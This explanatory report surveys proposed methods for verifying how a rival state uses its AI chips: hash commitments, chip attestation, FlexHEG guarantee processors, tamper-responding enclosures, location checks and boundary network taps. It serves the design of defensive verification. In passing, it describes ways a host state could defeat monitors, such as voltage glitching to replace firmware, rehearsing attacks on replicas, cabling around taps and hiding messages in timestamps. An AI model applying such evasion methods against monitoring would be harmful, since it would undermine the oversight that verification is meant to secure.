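# Verifying AI Compute Without Trusting the Host Country

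## The problem and what a trusted design must guarantee

AI compute verification is a set of methods, mostly not yet built, that one party could use to check what another party's AI chips are doing. The main proposed use is checking compliance with an international agreement. If two rival states promise to limit how they train or use advanced AI, each will want evidence that the other is complying, because a state that keeps its promise while its rival does not could end up at a disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse such limits unless they can check each other.

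Researchers concentrate on compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, because it is the hardest part of AI to hide. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, estimates that the computing power used for such training has doubled about every six months over the past decade, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

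### Two states and one cluster

Suppose state A hosts a cluster of 20,000 AI chips and has agreed with state B to use it only for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests), not for training (producing new models or improving old ones). B wants proof, but A will not show B its models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are commercial and perhaps military secrets. A also will not show B what its customers typed.

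A could offer B the cluster's logs, but A's engineers administer the computers that store them, so A could edit the logs, write them from scratch, or leave out the nights on which the cluster trained something. A digital signature would not help, because it shows only that A signed the file. B could not read even accurate logs, because they would contain the customer data that A refuses to disclose. B could ask to install its own recording equipment in the building, but A would have to assume that the equipment would copy the models and send them to B.

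The field calls A the host state, because the computers are on its territory and under the authority of its police. A is also the prover, which runs the monitored computers and must show that it follows the rules. B is the verifier, which checks whether A does. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret, and the verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal the prover's weights, code and training data.

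A hash function can stop A from secretly changing its records later. It turns a file of any length into a short string of digits, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash or work back from the hash to the file. If the contents are easy to guess, A adds a random number before hashing. Suppose A sends B a hash of the record for every workload, or job the chips run, at the time it runs. Each hash is a commitment, which fixes a record without revealing its contents. B can later pick a job at random and demand its record, and if A has doctored the record, the hash will not match. The inspection can take place in an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers at A's site from which only an agreed verdict may leave.

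A commitment stops A from changing a record later, but the record may have been false from the start. So B also needs to know where the record came from. One possible source is the chip. Some processors hold a secret key from the factory and use it to sign an attestation, a statement about the chip's identity and the software it is running. B can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Baker and colleagues note that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips because they help against ordinary hackers. But B can trust an attestation only as much as it trusts the firm that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and the secrecy of the key.

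A party's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for its security to hold. B's base includes whatever could feed it false evidence, and A's includes whatever could leak its secrets. Both sides want a small base because a small device is easier to examine. If the same processor is in both bases, the two rivals must each accept that it has no hidden functions. Whether such a mutually trusted chip can exist is one of the main disputes in the field.

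### Whose building it is

The example puts the cluster in a rival's data centre, the hardest arrangement for B. A's police guard the gate, A's courts can compel the operator, and A can refuse an inspector a visa. B has little recourse on the spot, but it can settle beforehand how obstruction will be treated. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation. They suggest that an AI agreement could also make refusal a violation in its own right.

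When a third country hosts the chips, an agreement has to say whether the prover is the tenant, the operator or the host state. The tenant knows what the workload is, the operator controls the machines, and the host state controls the police, and the tenant and operator may come from two other countries. Chinese companies have trained models on advanced US chips by renting capacity in Southeast Asian data centres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, which gave them computing power that export rules barred them from buying. Renting also defeats any check that depends on tracing shipments or on a chip's location, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. The chip can be where the records say it is while a developer on another continent uses it.

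Washington has begun to close this route unilaterally. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Four days later President Trump said that he would not let American companies build any data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he does this, there will be fewer new American clusters in third countries, though the existing ones will remain.

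A jointly run facility would remove part of the problem. The UN board lists neutral data centres, which the parties build and guard together, as a possible place to run the most sensitive computations. Each side could watch the hardware being installed, and neither could enter alone. This would not help with the clusters A already has unless A moved their work there. Baker and colleagues include a more modest version among their research tasks, in which small clusters that both sides can physically secure are used to analyse the evidence. Cankaya would keep even the analysis at the prover's own site, on the principle that confidential data should never leave the monitored facility, even if encrypted.

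### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues break verification down into four subgoals. "Declared" here means self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Applied to A, they come to this:

1. A's declarations are accurate. The models it reports, and their outputs, came about in the way it reports.
2. What A declares follows the rules. If the agreement demands that a model pass certain safety tests, the declared model passes them.
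3. A's known data centres do nothing that A has not declared.
4. A has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips, on which it could break the rules.

For an inference-only rule, the second subgoal is almost trivial, since any job that B can identify as inference complies by definition. Most of the difficulty is in the third, because B could have accurate records from 15,000 of A's chips and still not know what the other 5,000 are doing. No device in the cluster can achieve the fourth, because B could have flawless evidence about one building while A trains its forbidden model in another. Finding that second building requires informants, intelligence agencies and satellite images, which is partly why Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, some technical and some human.

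They also aim to catch only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months, and they deliberately exclude smaller projects. Verifying compliance with a rule does not guarantee a safe result. Even if B establishes beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, the model might still be dangerous.

A and B have also chosen a rule that is fairly easy to check. Cankaya regards the hardest violation to detect as a prover secretly running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Because the model is approved and the activity is inference, only the content of the requests reveals the violation. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch this by rerunning sampled jobs and comparing the results would also catch secret training or the use of an unapproved model.

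### Opponents who need to stay hidden

Against the intelligence service of a major power, it might seem that only perfect security would do. Cankaya rejects this standard and borrows a different one from cryptography, the covert adversary, which Aumann and Lindell described in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. A state inside an agreement fits the description, since it gains by appearing to comply. Such an opponent holds back when

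p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain from cheating. If A puts the gain at 50 and the cost of exposure at 100, in whatever units, any chance of detection above one half is enough.

This is why most designs need to check only a small sample. Suppose B examines one record in 10,000, chosen at random, and can recognise any forbidden job it examines. The chance that at least one of n forbidden jobs falls into the sample is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 100 forbidden jobs that is about 1%, for 10,000 it is 63%, and for 50,000 it is over 99%. A handful of forbidden requests would probably go undetected, but a long training run, which keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, would leave so many records that A would be very unlikely to escape detection. This calculation applies only to recorded jobs, because a job that the monitors never saw cannot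 be sampled.

Secrecy also makes sabotage harder. Cankaya observes that if A switched off B's monitors, B would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving. A would have to make the monitors keep producing plausible false hashes, and one failure would expose the scheme.

Both sides of the inequality have weak points. As Cankaya concedes, A can rehearse attacks in private on a replica of the monitoring system. It can then try on the real system only the attacks that have already worked many times, which lowers p, perhaps by a lot. G may also be enormous. If A would keep a decisive military advantage even after exposure, and values it at 150 against a cost of 100, then no monitoring deters it, since p cannot exceed 1. Cankaya asks readers how much secret computing would matter, for training or for inference, but leaves the question open. Without an answer, nobody can say how high p needs to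 be.

### What a reference architecture has to guarantee

A reference architecture is a published, generic design that says which parts a verification system has, what each must guarantee and who has to trust it. Cankaya's paper offers itself as a first one. For the cluster in the example, a design would have to give A and B six guarantees:

- True evidence. The records that B's checks rely on describe what the chips really did.
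- Complete evidence. No significant work escapes the record.
- No leak to the verifier. B learns the verdict that both sides agreed on in advance, and nothing else about A's models, code or customers.
- No single supplier or state whose word decides. If one manufacturer, or one government leaning on it, turns out to be dishonest, the system still works.
- A way to tell faults from cheating, which both sides accept before the first alarm.
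- A bearable cost, in money, in delay and in disruption to the cluster's ordinary business.

Few people would object to any of these aims, but there is disagreement about how far to take them and whether anyone can achieve them together.

One such disagreement is over how complete the evidence must be. The UN board lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things that parties could verify now or soon. Cankaya thinks these totals are not enough to rule out covert development, and asks instead for evidence that identifies every forward pass (one run of data through a model), but also asks readers whether this is "trying too much". A more detailed record can be used to check more rules, but it also contains more information that B could steal.

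The board calls this tension the transparency-security trade-off and warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal strategic information. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, already lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on inputs each keeps private, so that they learn only the result. The board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount. Everyone agrees that A's secrets need protection, but it remains unsettled whether existing hardware can protect them from B.

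The disagreement about suppliers goes deeper. The UN board would have several states audit the hardware and software together until they were confident that it held no back doors, and Baker and colleagues think that methods for comparing a finished chip with its published design might eventually work at scale. Cankaya argues that a state should never trust a digital processor it did not make, even after inspection, and so proposes a system with no shared chip. The checks can sit inside the AI chips, where the most information is available, if inspection is enough to establish trust. If Cankaya is right that it isn't, they have to sit outside, in separate devices that each side makes for itself.

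Telling faults from cheating is an unsolved problem more than a disputed one. A hash can fail to match because A cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce one or more false alarms daily. If B treats each one as a breach, the agreement will collapse within a month. If B starts ignoring them, A can pass off real cheating as a glitch, which lowers the cost of being caught (C in the deterrence condition). Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous signs. Cankaya calls for tests to catalogue the common false alarms and for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but no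 such procedure exists yet for AI.

Cankaya expects that, to be commercially and politically acceptable, a system must cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and the parties must be able to install it within weeks or months. Nobody has met these targets. The UN board gathered expert estimates for building checks into hardware that are robust enough for use between states. The estimates start at tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, and some experts thought it could not be done at all. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state will be able to get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Many of the devices they describe have not been built.

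### The politics in 2026

Demand for such tools now comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but don't ask any company to slow down now. They are particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can follow. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground, so the companies want a slowdown that a neutral party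 can verify.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue has any verification or enforcement attached, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), which classes them as confidence-building measures, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, rather than arms control. As of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would count as a reportable incident, according to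 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The US and China made more promises in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ found no details of what these would be or how they would apply. Bessent later added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions, but no written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Either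 side could break such a promise without the other noticing, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

The formal exchange promised in September had not yet taken place when the presidents met. The two sides had set it for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri urged them in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would bring the talks close to the second of the four subgoals. As of early December 2026, no account of the exchange's results appears to be public.

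## The case for building the checks into the chips

Promises like these would be easier to monitor if the evidence came directly from the chips. In the example of the 20,000 chips, B distrusts A's logs because A's engineers can edit them. If each chip recorded what it ran and signed the record with a key that A could not reach, B would rely much less on A's honesty. A could still withhold a record, but B would notice the gap, and A could not forge a replacement. Some of the technology already exists, because companies that rent computers from a cloud provider want similar assurance about the provider.

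### What a chip can prove today

An attestation relies on the key that the manufacturer builds into the chip and on a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine product. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes how the chip sends its signed claims and the certificate to a checking service, which compares the claims with a policy to decide whether to grant some privilege. The most important claims here are measurements, which are hashes of the software the chip has loaded.

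Confidential computing makes access to secrets depend on passing this check. The processor sets aside an encrypted region of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a company can use this to run its model on someone else's computers without exposing the weights:

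1. The model arrives encrypted. A program inside the protected environment asks an outside key service for the decryption key.
2. The program gathers signed reports from the central processor and the AI chip and sends them to the key service.
3. The key service forwards the reports to an attestation service, which compares the measurements with known good values. For specialised hardware it passes the job to the vendor, so Nvidia's own service checks reports from Nvidia chips.
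4. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the protected memory, and the program decrypts the model there and nowhere else.

A passed check proves only that a genuine chip from the named vendor had loaded a particular piece of software when it signed the report. B still has to find out what that software does. Trusted Computing Group warns that a bare hash means nothing if a state can compel the operator to install a compromised version. The hash becomes informative once independent experts have audited the code, or once the operator has published the code along with a log that nobody can alter.

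B also wants to know what the chip did after it loaded the software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab extends attestation to a whole training run. The hardware keys sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs all the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. B's auditor would not get the full logs from A, but a program inside the protected environment could examine them and sign a certificate that gives only the result. However, this does not stop A from running other, unchecked software on the same chips at another time.

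B has to trust Nvidia a great deal, because the company designs the chip, certifies its key and runs the service that checks its reports. B also has to assume that A cannot break into the chip. The technology was made to protect cloud customers from a provider's administrators, not from a provider that can attack the chip in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In one common attack, an intruder replaces the chip's built-in software, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the software's signature. A chip without defences against this accepts the replacement software. Trusted Computing Group adds that a malicious host can sometimes infer what is happening in the protected region from subtle leakage, such as changes in timing.

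### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal to reduce both dependence on one vendor and exposure to physical attack. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* called for AI chips to include a mechanism that anyone could audit and that would resist tampering, even by states. Petrie and Aarne then worked through the engineering for ARIA, a British public research agency. They mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but the full design exists only on paper.

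*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with two parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing between them. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the guarantee processor and protects them from interference.

The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could publish everything about it without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it redo a small sample of the chip's work. To detect hidden functions, inspectors could scan randomly chosen guarantee processors and compare them with the published design. Alternatively, three manufacturers could each supply a processor, and the majority result would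 be used when the processors disagreed. Rival states may not consider either method sufficient.

In the most robust version, the guarantee processor controls the only route for data and instructions into the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. This is meant to let B treat the AI chip as a black box. A's software declares each operation as it happens, for example that the chip has just multiplied two tables of numbers. The guarantee processor recalculates a few randomly chosen entries of the result and compares them with the chip's answer. If the chip did something else, some of the entries will be wrong.

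The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and controls which other interlocks receive the keys. This gives it a reliable map of which chips are working together. B needs the map because a single chip appears to be doing ordinary arithmetic whether it is training a model or running one, and only the traffic between chips shows how their computations combine.

An interlock has to handle more data the closer it sits to the chip. On Nvidia's H100, about 3,000 gigabytes a second move between the chip and its memory, 900 over the fast links between neighbouring chips, and 128 over the link to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. They therefore favour building the interlock into a replacement for the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Companies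 other than Nvidia can make these cards, and Amazon already fits its own to Nvidia racks. A network card can check traffic directly, but it has to fetch the contents of the chip's memory through several other components, and a skilled attacker might be able to feed it false readings. B would therefore still have to trust some hardware outside the interlock if it used this version, which would be the easiest to install.

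### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne work through one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations that go into a model. If B relied on ordinary accounts, A could report that 20% of its data centre was training models and 80% was answering users, while the whole site trained a single model. A could also describe one long training run as several unrelated short ones. The interlocks would prevent both tricks by counting, for every piece of data, all the work that could have influenced it:

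1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which erases anything left in its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new session number for itself and sets its count to zero. The count rises as its chip works.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log that lists every session that could have contributed, with the latest known count for each.
4. The receiving interlock copies any unfamiliar sessions into its own log. Where both logs contain the same session, it keeps the higher count.

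If Lᵢ(s) is the count that interlock i holds for session s, then on receiving data from interlock j it applies

Lᵢ(s) ← max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s))

and the work behind its data is the sum of Lᵢ(s) over all sessions.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, Y would report 3,000, and X would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, X's log contains 2,000 for X and 1,000 for Y, for the correct total of 3,000.

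The log stays small because it records only totals. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a cluster of a million chips needs a log of about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips routinely exchange. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log of every operation on 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte every second.

A chip might go on calculating after its interlock has sent the log but before the interlock has sent all the data. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this extra work to its count in advance, and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds the allowance.

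A could also try to hide past operations by saving a half-trained model, restarting the cluster and reloading the model as "outside data" with an operation count of zero. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. An auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data to confirm that people, not a model, produced it. Or the interlocks could accept outside data only if its hash had been on record for, say, three months. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would then need ten runs in sequence, which by their reckoning would take at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop A from splitting one run across clusters working in parallel, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly.

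The scheme depends on each interlock having an accurate count for its own chip, which Petrie and Aarne assume. They suggest taking the count from the chip's performance counters, the code it runs or its power use. Using the performance counters requires trusting the chip, and they describe power use as an approximation. The scheme also fits a different rule from the example's ban on training. To enforce that ban, the interlocks would have to recognise training, which Petrie and Aarne place among the more advanced checks that researchers have yet to develop.

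### Hardware that resists its owner

A guarantee processor next to the chip's memory would monitor the chip better than one on the network card. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes putting a small open-source chip, or chiplet, underneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that sit beside the main processor in AI hardware. It would observe the memory traffic directly, so nobody could feed it false readings through other components. It could take snapshots of the memory, log the chip's instructions, or redo random parts of the calculation without relying on the main processor. Because memory makers follow a common standard, one design could serve several brands of AI chip. Its position beneath the memory would also make it hard for an attacker to reach. The chiplet is a proposal, and it could only go into newly made hardware.

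The enclosure has to protect whichever processor does the checking, and how strong it must be depends on the adversary. A tamper-evident box is enough against a covert adversary, because A won't open it if B's inspectors would later notice. If A is willing to break the agreement openly, evidence after the fact is of little use to B. The box then has to be tamper-responding, which means it detects the intrusion and disables the chip before A can use it freely.

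Petrie and Aarne describe how such a box could work. A fine conductor winds through its walls while a circuit continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if a drill or probe breaks it. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery keeps them running if A cuts the power. The simplest response to tampering is to erase the secret keys, which protects the data but might leave the chip usable. The box could destroy the chip by discharging capacitors into it or by triggering one-way switches spread throughout its circuits. A more experimental method is to ignite a reactive powder on the chip's surface. Only the capacitors would be easy to add to existing hardware.

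Tamper-resistant enclosures already exist for other kinds of processor. In April 2025 IBM and a firm called Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under the American standard for secure cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM model had been broken. AI chips are harder to enclose because each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls. AI chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. If nobody may open the enclosures, the operator has to install spares and leave broken chips where they are.

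False alarms would also be costly. Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal could cause the loss of working equipment worth millions of dollars, and the mistake could not be reversed if the box had destroyed its contents.

### Checking where a chip is

Location is easier to check than workload, and this is the one chip-based check that governments and companies are now putting into wide use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

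d = c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is less than 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. To fake a nearby location, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and use it in a decoy near the server.

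Nvidia offers a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which began in December 2025 as an optional service for managing data centres. The customer installs a program that sends readings from the chips to Nvidia. The program estimates the chips' location from these readings and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The chip signs the readings using a certificate installed at manufacture, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* explains, and Nvidia's own attestation service verifies them.

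On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the previously optional service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia plans to inspect some sites in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

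Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and to tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The draft allowed for site inspections, company declarations or signal timing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which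 Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, assessed the options in September 2026. It found that signal timing was the most effective and cheapest method, but that it reveals smuggling only after it has happened and cannot switch off a stolen chip, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Foster therefore plans a further bill that would let a chip run only with a valid licence.

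These measures serve American export controls and would be less useful for a treaty between rivals. A location check could help B notice that registered chips had left a declared site, perhaps for a hidden one. But B would not learn what the chips were computing, and the check would not cover chips from makers outside the scheme. A Chinese host would also have little reason to send regular readings from its data centres to an American company that passes chip locations to American inspectors.

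### From one chip to a whole building

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to everything in the data centre. Processors, AI chips and network cards can already prove that they are genuine and up to date, but nobody has joined these proofs into one system. Aarne would combine them with tamper-evident security cameras whose footage outsiders could view, and with door controls whose records outsiders could verify. B could then use the footage and door records to check whether anyone had brought in machines that send no reports.

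The operator could use the combined evidence to prove specific claims about a model without revealing its weights. Aarne's examples include that the model is running with certain safeguards against misuse, or that it reasons in steps people can read. A commercial operator might want such a system anyway, to reassure customers and to show regulators at any moment that it meets their security rules. Researchers still have to develop the protocols, and Aarne argues that states cannot write an agreement around them until precise standards exist.

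### Advantages and objections

This approach promises B more detail than any other. A processor on the chip's data path or in its memory can examine individual operations, which equipment elsewhere in the building can only infer. It can also check automatically and release only a signed result, so B's staff would not have to read A's code or its customers' requests. They would visit occasionally to examine seals and take chips away for scanning. A guarantee processor can also block a forbidden job, whereas a monitoring device can only report it. For example, the processor could stop the chip when a licence expired, with several states jointly approving any change to the rules.

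Much of this depends on who holds the vendor's keys. Anyone who controls them can certify a counterfeit chip, which can sign whatever report its maker wants. Chinese inspectors checking an American cluster of Nvidia chips would have to assume that Washington could order Nvidia to certify counterfeits. American inspectors checking a Chinese cluster of Nvidia chips could trust the reports more, but the Chinese would worry about hidden functions that copied their data or disabled the chips. To reduce the dependence on one firm, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state monitor the factory and publish its own list of genuine keys, which others could compare. They concede that a state involved in the design could still plant subtle weaknesses, or use the guarantee system to sabotage a rival's chips.

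A also owns the building and can work on the chips in private. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, and they note that similar seals from the Cold War have apparently turned out to be breakable. They think the cost per chip is hard to estimate. That cost matters because A would need to break into only one chip to steal a secret it held, but into thousands to run a large training project. If A had opened 2,000 of the 20,000 boxes and B examined 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one opened box would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If A had opened only 20, it would be about 5%. Physical attack is therefore a poor way to hide large-scale training, provided that B's inspectors can recognise an opened box and A lets them freely choose which boxes to examine.

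The remaining objection is that this would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the process would end between the autumn of 2030 and late 2034. Replacement network cards could be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate, but A would find them easier to disconnect from the chips they were monitoring.

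## The case for a system with no shared chip

Cankaya's reference architecture avoids this wait by leaving the AI chips as they are. In the example, B would use equipment it had made to record what passes in and out of A's 20,000-chip cluster, rather than have the chips report on themselves. B would later check samples of the record, and A would watch B's equipment with equipment of its own. Cankaya argues that neither state would then have to trust the other's processors. They would only have to agree on a few simple optical parts, which carry data between the processors and which both can inspect.

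Cankaya published the design as a working paper in June 2026 to find out where other researchers disagreed. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes how a team of five had earlier developed the central idea for a research challenge and simulated it in software. All the components were already in use elsewhere, but the team had not built the combination in hardware.

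### The design choices

Working with existing chips is faster, and a better chip might not be worth the wait because nobody has found a way to prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden functions. The system therefore uses parts that companies already sell, from suppliers that can raise production quickly. It should cost no more than 10%, and ideally 1%, of what the monitored hardware costs. Cankaya thinks it would be sensible to pay far more to prevent a catastrophe, but expects a cheaper system to have a better chance.

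Cankaya also chose to record everything first and evaluate it later. The recording device has to handle all of A's traffic, including its secrets, at full speed, and keeping it simple leaves fewer openings for attack. Deciding whether a request served a forbidden purpose takes complicated software, which Cankaya confines to a sealed auditing environment that receives only a small sample. The delay also lets B re-examine old records if the rules change or B writes better software, so A would have to hide its cheating from programs that do not exist yet. This works only as long as A keeps the records, and Cankaya adds that penalties must still come soon enough to deter cheating.

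This system works only if both sides control what enters and leaves the building. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that network taps, which copy the traffic, have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Otherwise A could run a cable around them. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state in the foreseeable future. Cameras, sensors or guards would therefore continuously monitor the people who enter, the devices they touch, the cables to B's equipment and the outside perimeter. B's sensors would also check the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals, but could send B only an alarm. B would no longer depend on the AI chips' manufacturer, but would depend heavily on these controls, which operate on A's territory.

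### Recording at the boundary

An AI data centre has several internal networks. The backend networks carry model files and the intermediate numbers that chips exchange when they work on the same model. The frontend network carries users' requests and the model's answers, along with other files and administrators' commands. Cankaya would put the taps on the frontend because requests and answers reveal the most about what a workload was for, and the frontend has much less traffic to record.

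*Part III* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips at full capacity would handle about 200 million tokens (fragments of words) a second. Even if each token travelled in its own 250-byte packet, a connection of 400 gigabits a second would be enough. On the same assumptions, A's 20,000 chips would need 80 gigabits a second. Commercial devices that cost a few thousand dollars can process more than 800 gigabits a second.

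In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps at the boundary is below 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the expected traffic in requests and answers, and Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question. Network taps are already in routine use. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and American telephone and internet companies use taps to carry out legal wiretaps. But those taps do not have to satisfy two states that each expect the other to attack the equipment.

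The taps surround a group of machines and record only the traffic that crosses its boundary. For inference, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips, because the chips that run one copy of a model can exchange intermediate results inside it. A's cluster might consist of 50 groups of 400 chips. In training, many more chips exchange data with each other, so the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise B would need taps on the backend, where the traffic is so heavy that B could probably record only random samples.

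Encryption complicates the design because B's auditors will eventually have to read the recorded traffic. *Part III* assumes that A removes the encryption on its customers' connections before the traffic reaches the tap, and notes that unencrypted traffic is not unusual inside data centres. If A kept the encryption, it might have to deposit the keys with someone, or prove later what the traffic contained.

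### Devices that check each other

A tap built by B would receive everything that A's customers type, so A would fear that a hidden function was sending it to B. If A built the tap, B would fear that it was producing hashes of invented traffic. Cankaya proposes letting B build the tap but strictly limiting what it can do. It would be a fixed circuit without software that reads the addressing information on the outside of each packet but never interprets the contents. It would collect packets into groups, hash each group, sign the hash and send it out. It would not add the time, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, A and B would each record when the hashes reached them.

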